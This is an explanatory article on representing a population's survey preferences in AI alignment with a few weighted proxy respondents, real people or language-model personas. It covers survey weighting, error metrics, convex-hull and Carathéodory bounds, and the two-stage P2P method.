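# Representing a population's preferences in AI alignment with a few weighted survey respondents

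## What proxy respondents are and why alignment uses them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In alignment research, a proxy respondent, or proxy, is a respondent whose answers researchers use in place of those of a larger group, called the target population, such as US adults or the residents of Hong Kong. The proxy may be a person, or a language model told to answer as, say, a retired nurse in Ohio. Researchers cannot ask every member of the target population every question, so they have looked for small sets of proxies whose answers, suitably weighted, approximate the result the whole population would give.

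### How preferences reach AI systems

Human preferences enter AI systems in several ways. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, who are usually paid, compare two replies from a language model and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model so that its replies earn high predicted scores. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and have a model grade replies against them. Researchers also use human preferences to evaluate finished models, by asking a model opinion questions and comparing its answers with those of a real group. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that such questions have no single correct answer. Researchers therefore check whether the model's spread of answers matches the group's, a property they call distributional alignment.

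It is usually hard to say whose preferences these are. RLHF annotators are typically crowdworkers whom companies have screened. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as largely white and says the company's researchers selected for strong writing in the hope of getting better judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that relatively few datasets have a representative or diverse set of annotators, and attributes this to cost and the reliance on crowdworkers. It argues that if annotators have any authority of their own, they have it as a "mini-legislature", a randomly chosen group that stands for the community. A pool of crowdworkers selected for good writing does not fit that description. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists the minimum number of people needed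 to represent a population among its open questions. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) calls the relevant population for general-purpose models "ill-defined", because the training text, example answers and ratings come from different and often undocumented groups.

### Why surveys make a usable target

A good survey starts by naming the population it covers. The polling organisation Pew Research Center runs the American Trends Panel, which covers noninstitutionalized people aged 18 and over living in the United States. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) for the panel's 198th wave, in August 2026, describes how Pew drew households from a postal address file, what it paid respondents, and which population figures it used to weight the 5,166 people who answered.

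Researchers then need a survey to give them the share of the population that picks each option of each question. Together, these shares are the aggregate preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with Asian public opinion, shows the usual way to calculate them. Each respondent counts as 1 for the option chosen and 0 for the others, and a weighted average over respondents gives the shares. Once a pollster has published the shares, people who use them don't need the individual records. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for building on surveys, since the public files often withhold the sensitive details needed to construct a double of each respondent.

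The target is also imperfect. In Pew's August 2026 wave, 92% of invited panelists responded, but the response rate is 3% when it includes everyone who ignored the original recruitment letter or later dropped out. Weighting corrects for some of this nonresponse, but the "real" share is still an estimate, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the full sample and 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later.

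Survey answers are also stated preferences. Economists reserve "revealed" for preferences that show in what people actually choose, and Wang and colleagues concede that their data do not show revealed preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of evidence that survey answers depend on the wording. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", and adding an "I don't know" option shifts the results sharply. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues the same people, asked again months later, gave close to random answers.

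In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020), for example, 2,000 Americans rated the importance of various problems. They rated "critical AI systems failure", whose description mentioned the death of 10 percent or more of all humans, below "value alignment", whose description mentioned AI systems going against their users' values, for example by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe interpret this to mean that respondents gave the catastrophe a lower rating because they thought it unlikely. If so, the ratings mix importance with probability, and a perfect prediction of them would too. Because of problems like this, Wang and colleagues claim only to predict answers to further questions in the same survey, from the same population at the same time, and not a context-free preference behind those answers.

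### Pools, weights and two kinds of proxy

The proxy pool is the full set of candidates. Every candidate answers the same questions, and each gets a weight, which is the fraction of the total that the candidate's answer counts for. Write w_j for the weight of proxy j, and let d_jk be 1 if that proxy picks option k and 0 otherwise. The predicted share for option k is then

predicted share of k = w_1·d_1k + w_2·d_2k + … + w_J·d_Jk

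for a pool of J proxies. In the simplest case the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If three proxies have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the ones with 0.5 and 0.2 say yes, the prediction is 70% yes.

Sparse weighting gives most respondents in the pool a weight of zero, so the result depends on only a few proxies. This saves money when someone wants to ask those proxies new questions.

To find the weights, a researcher needs calibration questions, for which the population's real answers are already known. A good fit on these questions proves little, because with a few hundred adjustable weights and only a hundred or so questions, the researcher can closely match almost any set of published shares. A proper test uses the weighted proxies to predict the population's answers to held-out questions, which were not used in the fitting, before the researcher looks at the real answers.

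A human proxy is a person with their own opinions, who costs money to interview and gets tired. A simulated proxy is a language model answering under a persona, a short description of a real or invented person that the researcher puts in the prompt. It is cheap and can answer any number of questions, but it has no opinions in the human sense, and researchers have to test whether its answers resemble those of the people described. P2P, the method in *Prompts to Proxies*, generates a varied pool of simulated proxies and weights them with lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and so usually sets many of them to zero.

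Survey researchers have long used "proxy respondent" in another sense, to mean someone who answers for a particular absent person. In *Can the Short Set be answered by a proxy respondent?*, a guidance page on disability questions, the Washington Group prefers that people answer for themselves but makes an exception for those who cannot. It also accepts that in a census one member often reports for the whole household. Katz, Luck and Fulton (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies*, examine when such reports are feasible, given doubts about whether they are comparable with what each member would report directly. Yu (2013), in *Asking Questions about Household Member Activities to Improve Expenditure Reporting*, notes that proxies may misreport household spending because they never knew what the others spent or because they have forgotten.

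A household proxy of this kind can be wrong about the absent person, and an interviewer can check by asking that person. A member of a weighted pool doesn't represent any particular person, so no single member can be wrong in this way. Accuracy depends only on how close the pool's weighted total is to the population's answers.

### Three ways to stand in for a population

Wang and colleagues compare weighting a pool with two older approaches.

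One approach is to look for a single representative respondent. A person cannot represent the population on a question that divides people, because picking one option amounts to predicting that everyone will pick it. A language model might be able to, because its answer can vary between runs. Wang and colleagues set up such a baseline by telling a model to answer as an average US adult, asking it each question 300 times and counting the answers. The approach works only if one set of instructions can produce the population's whole spread of opinion on every question.

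Another approach is to match people one by one. For each real person, or each type of person, the researcher finds or creates a counterpart with the same age, sex, education, party and so on. With language models, this is called demographic conditioning. Pollsters do something similar with humans. For Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000, matching them on gender, age, race and education to a sample drawn from a large census survey. Matching assumes that people with the same traits give similar answers, at least on average. Using simulated proxies also assumes that a model given a description of such people answers as they do.

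A weighted pool only has to match the population's overall result, so its personas don't need to correspond to particular people or groups. Suppose 60% of a population favours some policy, and the pool holds a farmer persona that favours it and a student persona that opposes it. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the result exactly, whether farmers are half the population or 1% of it. With more questions, the same two weights have to work for all of them at once. This is much harder, which is why it helps to have a large and varied pool to choose from.

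This requires less than matching people does, and success shows less. A weight of 0.6 on the farmer does not mean that 60% of the population resembles a farmer, or even that farmers favour the policy. Very different sets of proxies can also produce the same totals, so we cannot tell from the published shares alone which set reflects the population's true make-up.

### Weighting to the census and weighting to answers

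Pollsters weighted respondents long before anyone used language models, and their method is easy to confuse with the fitting described above. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) starts with the simplest case, post-stratification. If a sample has 4 women and 6 men but the population is half women and half men, each woman gets a weight of 0.125 and each man about 0.083, so that the weights for each sex add up to 0.5.

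With several traits, there are soon more combinations than respondents. The common remedy is raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle. For example, a sample of 100 might have 40 younger women, 30 older women, 10 younger men and 20 older men, while the population is 50% women and 40% younger people. Correcting for sex first scales the women down and the men up until each group totals 50. Younger people are then 45.2% of the sample, so the next step scales them down to 40%, which also reduces the women to 48.7%. The corrections for sex and age alternate, with smaller changes each round, until both totals match the population.

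Raking produces the most evenly spread weights that match the census targets. In its ordinary form, it doesn't use answers to the questions under study. The pollster matches the population's mix of people and trusts that the mix of opinions will follow. A researcher who fits weights to answers instead chooses them to match published opinions, without constraining the mix of people. The researcher must therefore already have the same population's answers to related questions, whereas a pollster can rake a survey on a brand-new topic.

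The mathematics is nearly the same, though. Barratt and colleagues look for weights that bring certain averages over the sample close to target values, and such an average can be the share of women or the share who answer yes to a calibration question. Their framework also covers a form of sparse weighting with real people, in which k members of the sample each get a weight of 1/k and everyone else gets zero. They suggest it for cases where further testing is expensive. The distinction is also blurred in practice, since Pew weights its panel to match party affiliation and the 2024 presidential vote as well as age, education and race, and a person's vote partly reflects their opinions.

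### Measuring the gap

To judge a set of weighted proxies, researchers need to measure how far the predicted shares are from the real ones. For example, an invented question about confidence in tech companies might have four ordered options and two sets of predictions.

| Option | Real share | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
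| Not too much | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared gaps. For prediction A, the gaps are −0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0. Their squares sum to 0.02, and dividing by the four options gives an MSE of 0.005. The square root is about 0.07, so a typical miss is about 7 percentage points. Prediction B has gaps of the same size on different options, so its MSE is also 0.005.

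Yet B looks worse, because it has moved a tenth of the population from the most confident answer to the least confident. Earth mover's distance (EMD) captures this difference. It treats the shares as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of steps. Prediction A requires moving 0.10 by one step, so its EMD is 0.10. Prediction B requires moving the same amount by three steps, so its EMD is 0.30. (Some researchers divide by the length of the scale, which here would give 0.03 and 0.10.) EMD makes sense only when the options have an order. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses it for ordered options, under the name 1-Wasserstein distance. For unordered options, it uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps.

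Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both sets of shares with their average, using logarithms of ratios, so an error on a rare option counts more than an equal error on a common one. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no option in common. Prediction A has a JSD of about 0.010 and B about 0.017, because B doubles the share of an option that only a tenth of people chose. Wang and colleagues report 1 minus JSD, so that higher is better. Some software returns the square root instead, which would turn 0.010 into 0.10, so JSD scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

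These numbers mean little without a baseline. A guess of 0.25 for every option gets an MSE of 0.0125 on the question above. On a question where the real shares are 0.85, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, the same guess gets 0.121, nearly ten times as much. *Speak vs. Know* ranks 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers match those of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a language model trained mostly on English and Western text, and Mongolia comes second. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its own answers widely will score well there without any knowledge of Mongolia.

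## When a few weighted respondents can match a population's answers

To see what a pool can and cannot match, write each respondent's answers as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for every option of every question. Someone who says yes to a yes/no question and then picks the last of three options has the list (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Mathematicians call such a list a vector. The population's aggregate preference is a vector of the same length with shares in place of ones and zeros, and it is the weighted average of the vectors of everyone in the population. The researcher wants a weighted average of the proxies' vectors that equals it:

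r_pop = w_1·r_1 + w_2·r_2 + … + w_J·r_J

Here r_j is the vector of proxy j, and the weights are, as before, non-negative and sum to one.

Some of the entries are redundant. The shares for each question sum to one, so the last share follows from the others. A yes/no question therefore contributes one free number, and a question with five options contributes four. The total, d, is the number of options minus one, summed over all questions. Yes/no questions need only their "yes" entries, so (1, 0) means yes to the first question and no to the second.

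### The convex hull

With two yes/no questions, each respondent's answers correspond to a corner of a square: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). The weighted averages of two respondents fill the line between them, and those of three fill a triangle. The convex hull of a pool is the set of all weighted averages its members can produce. Some set of weights matches the target exactly if and only if the target lies in the hull.

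Suppose nobody in the pool says yes to both questions, while 60% of the population says yes to the first and 70% to the second. Each proxy gives at most one yes, but the population averages 1.3 per person, so no weights can match both shares. The closest the pool can come is 45% and 55%, which is 15 percentage points too low on both questions. Adding more proxies with the same three answer patterns doesn't help. The pool could still match either share on its own, because it contains both yes and no answers to each question. A researcher therefore can't show that a pool is adequate just by checking that its members disagree on each question.

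The counting argument generalises. A target lies outside the hull exactly when some way of scoring answers gives the population a higher average score than any single proxy gets. More questions allow more ways of scoring, so the pool has more ways to fail. *Kpop* (2021), a paper on survey weighting, raises the same concern about samples of real people: non-negative weights that match the population may not exist if the sample differs too much from it, and the problem gets worse as pollsters try to match more quantities.

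Negative weights make it possible to match some targets outside the hull. In the example, weights of 0.6 on the proxy (1, 0), 0.7 on (0, 1) and −0.3 on (0, 0) sum to one and match the target exactly. Wang and colleagues allow negative weights in their lasso fit. However, the weights are then no longer fractions of a total, and they can produce impossible predictions. If only the proxy (0, 0) says yes to a third question, the predicted share of people saying yes is −30%.

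### What it takes for a model to be able to represent people

The convex hull condition applies to one pool and one target. Wang and colleagues extend it to every person and every persona a language model could adopt. They call a population's preferences "revealed-learnable" if every weighted average of people's answer vectors lies in the convex hull of the vectors the model can produce.

They prove that mixtures of personas can reproduce any population's answers if they can reproduce any individual's. For example, if the answers of someone who makes up 10% of the population match an even mixture of two personas, each of those personas gets a weight of 5%. Adding up these weights for everyone reproduces the population's answers. The converse also holds, because a single person counts as a population.

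Demographic conditioning requires more than this in the same framework, because it must match each person's answers with a single persona, while a weighted pool can use a mixture. A representative respondent requires even more, because one persona must reproduce the whole population's average answers. This is possible for every population make-up only if any average of the answer vectors that single respondents can give is also one that a single respondent can give. People who must pick one option don't meet this condition, but Wang and colleagues think language models come closer, because prompting and further training can shift the probability of each answer.

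How much weaker the requirement for a pool is depends on how consistent the answers are. If every person and every persona picks the same option each time they are asked a question, each person's vector is a corner of the set of possible results, and a corner is not an average of any other points. A person is then learnable only if some persona gives identical answers to every question, which is also what demographic conditioning requires. The two requirements differ only when answers vary. Someone who says yes 60% of the time can be represented by a 60/40 mixture of a persona that always says yes and one that always says no, even if the model has no persona that says yes 60% of the time.

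Matching one published result requires a much weaker condition than learnability. Suppose half of a population says yes to both of two questions and the other half says no to both, so the published result is 50% yes on each. Two equally weighted proxies, one who says yes only to the first question and one who says yes only to the second, match this result exactly. But neither proxy answers like anyone in the population, and the pair would put the share of people who say yes to both questions at zero, when it is half.

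Conversely, a researcher can fail even when learnability holds. Learnability means that suitable personas exist somewhere among all those the model could adopt, but the 300 in a particular pool may not include them, and the calibration questions may not be enough to find the right weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't bound the error when the pool and the number of questions are finite.

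### How many proxies an exact match needs

Carathéodory's theorem limits how many proxies are needed. If a target described by d numbers lies in the convex hull of a pool, then a weighted average of at most d + 1 members of the pool can match it exactly.

The proof moves weight between proxies without changing the result. Take four respondents and two yes/no questions. A says yes to both, B only to the first, C only to the second, and D to neither. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 give 60% yes on the first question and 40% on the second. Together, A and D give one yes to each question, and so do B and C. A researcher can therefore take 0.2 from both B and C and add 0.2 to both A and D without changing either total. C then has zero weight and drops out, leaving A with 0.4, B with 0.2 and D with 0.4. That is three proxies, or d + 1 for two yes/no questions. Such a shift exists whenever more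 than d + 1 proxies have positive weight, so the researcher can repeat the step until at most d + 1 remain.

For a real survey, this number may not be small. One of the Pew surveys that Wang and colleagues use, on trust in science, has 129 questions with a total of 517 options, so d = 517 − 129 = 388 and the theorem guarantees an exact match with 389 proxies. Their pool normally contains only 300, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that even one can be dropped. They fit the weights on about 85% of the questions, which lowers the limit to roughly 330, still above 300.

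Some targets need fewer than d + 1 proxies. A unanimous population needs only one, and in the example above B and C can match the target alone with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But if the pool's answers vary in all d directions, a target picked at random from the hull will almost always need the full d + 1, because fewer weights can't adjust d shares independently. Researchers also don't need an exact match, since the published shares are only estimates.

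### Approximate matches with fewer proxies

An approximate match needs far fewer proxies. One way to find them is to start with weights that match the target exactly, treat those weights as probabilities, and draw k proxies at random with replacement, giving each draw a weight of 1/k. Mathematicians call this Maurey's empirical method, and *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs* (2014) uses it to prove an approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem.

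To find the error, consider an option that a share p of the population picks. Let X be 1 if a drawn proxy picks that option and 0 if not. Because the original weights match the target, X equals 1 with probability p, and its average is p. Since X is either 0 or 1, X² is the same as X, so the average of X² is also p. The variance of X is the average of X² minus the square of the average, or p − p² = p(1−p). The sum of k independent draws has a variance of k·p(1−p). Dividing the sum by k to get the predicted share divides the variance by k², which leaves

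expected squared error = p(1−p)/k

The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula. The same k proxies answer every question, and the expected error on each option depends only on that option's own share. This is also the sampling error of an ordinary random poll of k people. The square root gives the typical miss, in percentage points:

| Proxies drawn (k) | Option picked by 50% | Option picked by 10% |
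|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 389 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

For a question with real shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the average of p(1−p) over the four options is 0.175. Thirty-five draws therefore give an expected MSE of 0.005.

At least one set of k proxies must do at least as well as the average draw, so a researcher can draw many sets and keep the best. The guarantee covers the average squared error over all options, not the error on each option. With several hundred options, a typical draw will miss about one in twenty of them by more than double the amounts in the table.

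The general theorem applies to any points in space, not only survey answers. If the points lie within a distance of 1 from some centre, then for any target in their convex hull, some k of them, with repeats allowed, have an average within 1/√k of the target. Tinarrage (2026), in *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement*, notes that no better bound holds for all dimensions, and proves a sharper one for a known dimension d. For the survey with d = 388, the sharper bound improves the guarantee for 50 proxies by only about 7%.

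A researcher who fits proxies to the data may need fewer of them than one who draws them at random and weights them equally. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits groups of up to eight reward models so that together they match the fraction of annotators who preferred one reply to another. A single model that always picks one reply can't match a divided vote. On held-out prompts, larger groups came closer to the real fractions, but the gains tapered off at around six models. The models were trained for this purpose rather than drawn from a fixed pool, so the result does not test the formula, but it suggests that a handful of members can capture much of the disagreement in simple two-way choices.

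The formula for random draws assumes that some set of weights matches the population exactly. When the target is outside the hull, no such weights exist, and the error also includes the squared distance to the nearest reachable result. In the earlier example, the pool could reach only 45% on a question where the population stood at 60%, which adds 0.0225 to the squared error. Using fifty draws adds about 0.005 more, and further draws can reduce only this second part.

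The draws also reproduce the weighted pool's answers rather than the population's. The two agree on calibration questions because the researcher fitted the weights that way, but they may differ widely on a new question.

### Equally good fits with different predictions

Now ask A, B, C and D a third question, to which A and D say yes and B and C say no. Their full vectors are:

| Respondent | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Weight |
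|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | t |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 − t |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 − t |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | t |

The first two questions are the calibration questions, with real shares of 60% and 40% yes, and the third is held out. Only A and B say yes to question 1, so if A has weight t, B must have 0.6 − t to bring the total to 60%. Likewise, C must have 0.4 − t to reach 40% on question 2. The weights sum to one, which leaves t for D. All four weights are nonnegative as long as t is between 0 and 0.4.

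Every value of t in that range fits the calibration questions perfectly. The predicted share for question 3 is the weight of A plus the weight of D, or 2t, which runs from 0% to 80%. A researcher can therefore learn almost nothing about question 3 from a calibration error of zero. Even the range is unreliable, because it holds only if everyone in the population answers like one of these four people. If 60% of the population answered (1, 0, 1) and 40% answered (0, 1, 1), the calibration shares would be the same, but everyone would say yes to question 3.

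Looking for the sparsest fit doesn't settle the prediction, because using only B and C gives 0% and dropping C instead gives 80%. These sparse solutions are the two extremes. If the weights are non-negative, lasso can't choose between the exact fits either, because the absolute values of the weights sum to one for every t. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, where the penalty mainly discourages negative weights.

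The example fails because these four respondents say yes to question 3 exactly when their answers to the first two questions agree, and the separate shares for those questions don't show how often that happens. If the pollster had also published that 20% of people said yes to both, A's weight would have to be 0.2 and the prediction would be 40%.

Suppose instead that everyone, in the pool and in the population, answers question 3 the same way as question 1. Then every exact fit predicts 60%, which is correct. Exact fits also predict correctly whenever the same formula gives each proxy's and each real person's answer to the new question as a fixed weighted sum of their answers to the calibration questions, plus a constant. Real surveys fall somewhere in between. How well the weights predict a new question depends on two things that the calibration error doesn't measure: how closely the new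 question is related to the calibration questions, and whether that relationship is the same among the proxies as among real people.

Non-uniqueness extends beyond this example. Wang and colleagues prove that when demographic conditioning can reproduce a population, other sets of personas can too. Their proof replaces one person with a mixture that has the same average answers, which gives a new set only if that person's answers vary. If answers are fixed, the alternatives come from swapping groups, as when A and D together replace B and C.

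A researcher can also report the whole range of predictions instead of picking one set of weights. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) takes this approach to samples that don't represent their population. Known population averages, such as census figures, rule out the weights that conflict with them, and the remaining weights give a range of possible estimates. For A, B, C and D that range would be 0% to 80%, which shows that the calibration questions don't settle the third question. The range would still depend on who is in the pool, and it would exclude the correct answer, 100%, for the population in which everyone says yes.

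### Choosing one set of weights

Anyone who needs a single prediction must have a rule for choosing among the weights that fit. Barratt and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Their method looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimise

distance from the targets + λ × penalty on the weights

The researcher can measure the distance as the sum of squared gaps, require an exact match, or accept anything within a range, such as 49% to 51% women. The penalty expresses what kind of weights the researcher prefers. For example, it can forbid giving anyone more than twice an equal share or less than half of one. The number λ sets the trade-off between a closer match and weights the researcher prefers.

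Many versions of this problem are convex, which makes them easy to solve. In a convex version, the average of any two acceptable sets of weights is also acceptable, and it scores no worse than the average of their two scores. An algorithm can therefore improve the weights step by step without getting stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

One such version picks the exactly matching weights with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Raking follows this rule, which always gives a single answer. For A, B, C and D, entropy is greatest when t² = (0.6 − t)(0.4 − t), so t = 0.24. The four weights are 0.24, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.24, and the prediction for question 3 is 48%.

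Since 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, the rule amounts to assuming that people's answers to the first two questions are unrelated. That may be a sensible default, but the data don't support 0.24 over any other value of t. If everyone who says yes to question 2 also says yes to question 1, then t should be 0.4 and the prediction should be 80%.

Barratt and colleagues tried the rule on a large telephone survey by the US health agency CDC, with 437,436 respondents. They drew a deliberately skewed sample of 10,000, in which 41.2% were women, compared with 54.8% in the full data. They then weighted it to match 357 quantities, including sex, general health, and the combinations of state with age and of education with income. They checked the weights on height and body weight, which they had not used in the fitting. The largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the true one fell from 0.078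 to 0.008 for height and from 0.064 to 0.009 for body weight.

This is a favourable case because a respondent's chance of entering the skewed sample depended only on the same 357 quantities, so weights that matched them could undo the skew. Weighting might not correct a pool of invented personas in the same way, because they may differ from real people in ways that the calibration questions don't measure. Barratt and colleagues add that matching on sex and age group alone would have improved the results for height and body weight by a similar amount. The check therefore succeeded largely because sex and age group are closely related to height and body weight.

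### Choosing a subset of fixed size

The same framework covers choosing exactly k respondents with equal weights, such as 50 people from a pool of 300. Each predicted share must then be a multiple of 1/k, so an exact match is usually impossible and the aim is to get as close as possible.

This version is no longer convex. The average of two different subsets of 50 has some weights of 1/100, which breaks the rule that every weight must be 1/50 or zero. An algorithm therefore can't move smoothly from one candidate to a better one. There are more than 10^57 ways to choose 50 respondents from 300, too many to check one by one.

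Adding the best respondent at each step can also fail. Suppose the pool contains only A, B and C, and 60% of the population says yes to each of questions 1 and 2. The best single respondent is A, whose answers are 40 points too high on both. But the best pair is B and C, which gives 50% on each question and misses by 10 points. Adding B or C to A gives 100% on one question and 50% on the other.

Barratt and colleagues show that choosing the best subset is hard in a more formal sense, because a fast exact method would also solve 0–1 integer programming. That is a large class of yes-or-no planning problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Existing software can often find the best subset when the pool is small. For larger pools, Barratt and colleagues offer an approximate method that keeps several copies of the weights, adjusts each copy to meet one requirement, and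 repeatedly adjusts the copies to bring their values closer. One copy must represent a subset of k respondents, so the method sets its k largest weights to 1/k and the rest to zero.

They used it to choose 500 of the 10,000 respondents in the skewed CDC sample, which took less than 12 seconds. For comparison, they drew 200 random subsets of the same size, using the maximum-entropy weights as probabilities. The optimised subset matched the 357 target quantities better than any of the 200. It had no consistent advantage on the held-out traits. It came closer than 68.5% of the random subsets to the true distribution of body weight, but closer than only 36.5% of them to that of height.

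## How a proxy pool is built, weighted and tested in simulation

P2P has two stages. In Stage 1, language models write a few hundred personas and answer survey questions as each of them. In Stage 2, a regression assigns the weights. Wang and colleagues first divide the survey's questions into three groups, containing 70%, 15% and 15% of them. Stage 1 uses the wording of the first group. Stage 2 uses the population's answers to the first two groups, which are the calibration questions. The third group is the held-out test. The Pew survey on trust in science has 129 questions, so Stage 1 uses about 90, Stage 2 adds 19 and the test uses 20.

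### From attributes to personas

Wang and colleagues build the proxy pool from a list of attributes, such as religious affiliation, trust in government or aversion to risk. They sort these into groups called modes, each covering one subject, such as economics, political ideology or the Big Five personality traits. They supply many of the attributes in advance and have a language model read the Stage 1 questions and suggest others that might affect people's answers, so that a survey on guns gets attributes a general list might lack.

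To create a persona, P2P draws up to ten attributes and prompts a language model to write a one- or two-sentence description that gives each attribute a value. As an invented example, the three attributes above might produce a 58-year-old churchgoing truck driver from rural Georgia who distrusts federal agencies and never gambles. P2P instructs the model to describe realistic and demographically plausible people who vary in age, gender, race, education, region and ideology. A model then receives the persona and a survey question and returns the text of one answer option. With 300 personas and 100 questions, this produces 30,000 answers. A typical run takes 26 minutes, most of which is spent collecting model output.

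In P2P an attribute produces the opinion, whereas a real survey respondent's party membership is evidence of opinions the person already holds. Wang and colleagues therefore call attributes "control handles". An attribute is useful if changing it changes the model's answers, so it doesn't matter whether truck drivers from Georgia really distrust federal agencies.

### Measuring how varied the answers are

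Wang and colleagues measure variety with question entropy. If a fraction p_k of the proxies picks option k of a question with K options, the question entropy is

H = −(p_1·log₂ p_1 + p_2·log₂ p_2 + … + p_K·log₂ p_K) / log₂ K

Options that nobody picks contribute zero. Dividing by log₂ K puts all questions on the same scale, from 0 when every proxy gives the same answer to 1 when the proxies split evenly. For 300 proxies answering a question with four options, the entropy is 1 if 75 pick each option, and 0.31 if 270 pick the first option and 10 pick each of the others.

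With the second pool, a researcher could still match any result on this one question by weighting the thirty dissenters heavily. But if only ten proxies hold a minority opinion, the researcher has few combinations of other opinions to choose from among them, so the other questions become harder to fit. A pool with higher entropy offers more combinations.

Entropy doesn't show how answers to different questions combine, though. The earlier pool, where nobody says yes to both questions, has an entropy of 0.92 on each question if equal numbers of proxies answer (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). That is close to the maximum, but the target still lies outside the pool's convex hull.

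### Favouring the attributes that add variety

P2P starts with ten personas from each mode. On the science survey, this first round produces 110 personas. By default there are then five more rounds, which bring the total to 300. Before each round, P2P gives every mode a variability score:

V(mode) = sum over the Stage 1 questions of H(mode's proxies) / H(all proxies)

The division raises a mode's score when its proxies disagree on questions where the rest of the pool agrees. Suppose the whole pool has an entropy of 0.8 on one question and 0.2 on another. An economics mode with entropies of 0.8 and 0.1 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A religion mode with entropies of 0.4 and 0.4 scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Religion scores higher even though its proxies disagree slightly less overall, because they disagree more on the second question, where the whole pool disagrees less.

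A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by making each mode's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If these were the only two modes, religion would get 73% of the draws. With 90 questions instead of two, the scores can differ by much more. A gap of 4.5 points, or an average of 0.05 per question, would give the higher-scoring mode 99% of the draws, unless the software rescales the scores first.

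Most new personas come from a second mechanism, question patching. After each round, P2P finds the three questions with the lowest entropy and asks a language model which attributes would divide people on each. P2P allocates 75% of the next round's personas to these attributes. If a question keeps appearing among the lowest three, P2P combines its attributes with those of the best-scoring mode. On the science survey, average entropy was 0.445 with patching and 0.399 without it. In a longer example run on the same survey, entropy rose noticeably for many questions in the first round. Later gains were small, and some questions lost a little entropy.

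Stage 1 doesn't use the target population's answers, so two populations that answered the same questions can share one pool and differ only in the weights. But Stage 1 also treats questions on which real people agree the same way as questions on which the model is too uniform. If 97% of the public and 97% of the proxies give the same answer, the pool is already accurate on that question, but patching will still add personas to create disagreement, and Stage 2 then has to give them little weight.

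### Fitting the weights

Stage 2 compares the proxies with the population for the first time. It looks for the weights w_j that minimise

(1/2n) · Σ (real share − predicted share)² + α · Σ |w_j| + 100 · Σ (m_i − 1)²

The first sum covers all n options of the questions used in the fitting and measures how far the weighted proxies' predictions are from the published results. The second is the lasso penalty, summed over all the proxies. In the third, m_i is the total of the predicted shares for question i, so this term penalises totals that differ from 100%.

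Every proxy picks exactly one option per question, so the predicted shares for any question add up to the sum of the weights. The third term is therefore an indirect way of making the weights sum to one. Wang and colleagues write it separately for each question in case a proxy leaves some unanswered, although by default they remove such proxies from the pool.

On the 14 Pew surveys in their main test, the totals were between 0.911 and 1.000. The lasso penalty favors smaller weights, which would explain why the totals fall below one rather than above it. But with a factor of 100, the totals at the formula's exact minimum would be much closer to one, so the software may scale the term differently or stop before reaching the minimum. Wang and colleagues calculate MSE on these raw predictions. For JSD and EMD, they first set negative predictions to zero and rescale each question's shares to sum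 to one.

The researcher chooses α by cross-validation. They fit the weights on part of the calibration data with many values of α, measure the error on the rest, and keep the value with the lowest error. In the example run on the science survey, that value was 0.00162.

The first sum has a term for each option, so a question with ten options contributes five times as many terms as a yes/no question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the fit favour questions with finer scales. P2P can also give every question equal influence, but doing so made almost no difference on the science survey.

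### What the lasso penalty does when weights sum to one

In an ordinary lasso regression, reducing a weight lowers the penalty by α times the reduction, so a candidate that contributes little to the fit ends up with a weight of zero. When the weights must sum to one, any reduction in one proxy's weight must be added to others, so the total penalty stays the same.

The algebra takes two lines. Let N be the combined size of all the negative weights. The positive weights must then add up to 1 + N, so the absolute values of all the weights add up to 1 + 2N. The lasso penalty is therefore

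α · (1 + 2N)

which depends only on the negative weights. This is the reason for Wang and colleagues' caveat that the penalty "mainly prices negative weight": without negative weights, three proxies cost as much as three hundred.

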